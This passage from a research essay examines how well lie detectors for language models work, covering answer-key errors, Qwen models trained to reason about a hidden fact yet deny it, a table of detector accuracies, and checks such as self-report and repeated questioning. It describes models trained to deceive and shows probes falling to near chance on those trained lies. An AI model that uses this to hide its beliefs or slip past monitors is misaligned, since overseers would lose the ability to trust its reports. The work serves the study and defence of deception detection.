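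The argument builds on Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it guarded a secret facility and had a reason to lie to the president. The reply described the guard's posture and expression, as if the model were writing a story. When a prompt instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was hard to get the model to drop that claim. Smith and colleagues suggest that the prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

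Errors in answer keys cause similar problems. Liars' Bench, a test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), includes questions that models answer correctly in harmless contexts but may answer wrongly when a correct answer could help someone cause harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies. The checking model disagreed with the key on 34% of replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, but it also makes mistakes, so these are not exact error rates.

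To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Each version reasoned about a hidden fact or behaviour but denied it in the reply. One treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, which suggests that it had learned the belief and not just memorised a denial.

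The researchers then compared detectors on lies that a prompt had requested and lies that training had produced. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
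| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The deception probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it ranked many lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on harmless text no longer separated the two. Training is not the only cause of the drop, since the probe also did no better than guessing when an ordinary Qwen model was prompted to keep the same secret about gender.

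Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of verification is partly circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it states, researchers must already have a way to detect the lie. The resulting tests leave out lies that no current method can reveal, which may also be the hardest for a probe to detect.

### What the remedies cost

The evidence for adding a third label is strongest for statements about invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe gave that label to nearly all such statements and rarely to true or false ones. If all 90 statements in the example that were neither true nor false were guesses about invented names, such a probe would do about as well as the imagined filter. Fiction and opinions would probably need their own training examples. When Levy added stories to a probe's training data as examples of honest text, the probe mostly stopped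 flagging fiction but still reacted to correct reasoning and code.

A probe can also abstain when it is unsure. If a two-way probe abstained only when its score was near the boundary, it would still judge the many invented-name statements that get confident scores. Conformal prediction, at Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's setting, would withhold judgement on about 100 of the 1,000 assertions in the example, more than the 72 that the original rule flags. People would have to check these assertions or let them through, including any lies.

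A lie detector could include a familiarity check, so that it gives no verdict when the model doesn't recognise a name. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Brzezinka suggest that such a check is feasible, though its accuracy would vary between models. It would not help with opinions or with well-known fiction such as Bikini Bottom, and it would miss cases where the model recognises a person but hasn't learned the fact in question. It would also stop the detector from flagging the model's bluffs about unfamiliar names.

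When familiarity is low, changing the detector's warning would be safer than removing it. If a model makes a confident claim about a name it doesn't recognise, the detector could mark the claim as unsupported, which would keep bluffs visible without calling every guess a lie. There seems to be no published test of this combination in a lie detector. It would have to use the model's wording to correctly distinguish a guess, such as "Staakess is probably in Marbate", from a bluff, such as "I know that Staakess is in Marbate".

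Behavioural tests look for evidence outside the original statement. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked models a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on the replies. The classifier learned from GPT-3.5's lies about facts and also worked on other models and other kinds of lie. But the version that Cooney and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on their models trained to lie.

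Asking a model directly whether it lied is simpler than using a truth probe. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking censored models to classify their own answers was a strong baseline. But models can also confess falsely. When Cooney and colleagues asked models about hidden behaviours they had never learned, Llama 3.3 70B admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

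A second model can look for lies in the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. This method had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. It reached only 0.53 on prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way.

Asking the same question again in a neutral setting could separate several of the six cases. To build one of its tests, *Telling FIBS* (2026) kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then used a misleading hint to make it switch. The same check could follow a probe's flag:

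| Original assertion | Expected answers in ten new conversations |
|---|---|
| Lie | A consistent answer that contradicts the assertion |
| Honest mistake | The same wrong answer each time |
| Guess or bluff | Varied answers, or admissions that the model doesn't know |

Checking all 72 flags in the example would take 720 new answers. The results would not be conclusive, because a model can invent the same detail every time, and a hint or role may change its belief instead of making it lie. The check also fails if training taught the model to tell the same lie everywhere, or if the lie concerns something that happened only in the original conversation. If the check runs only on flagged assertions, it can't catch a bluff that the probe scored as true.
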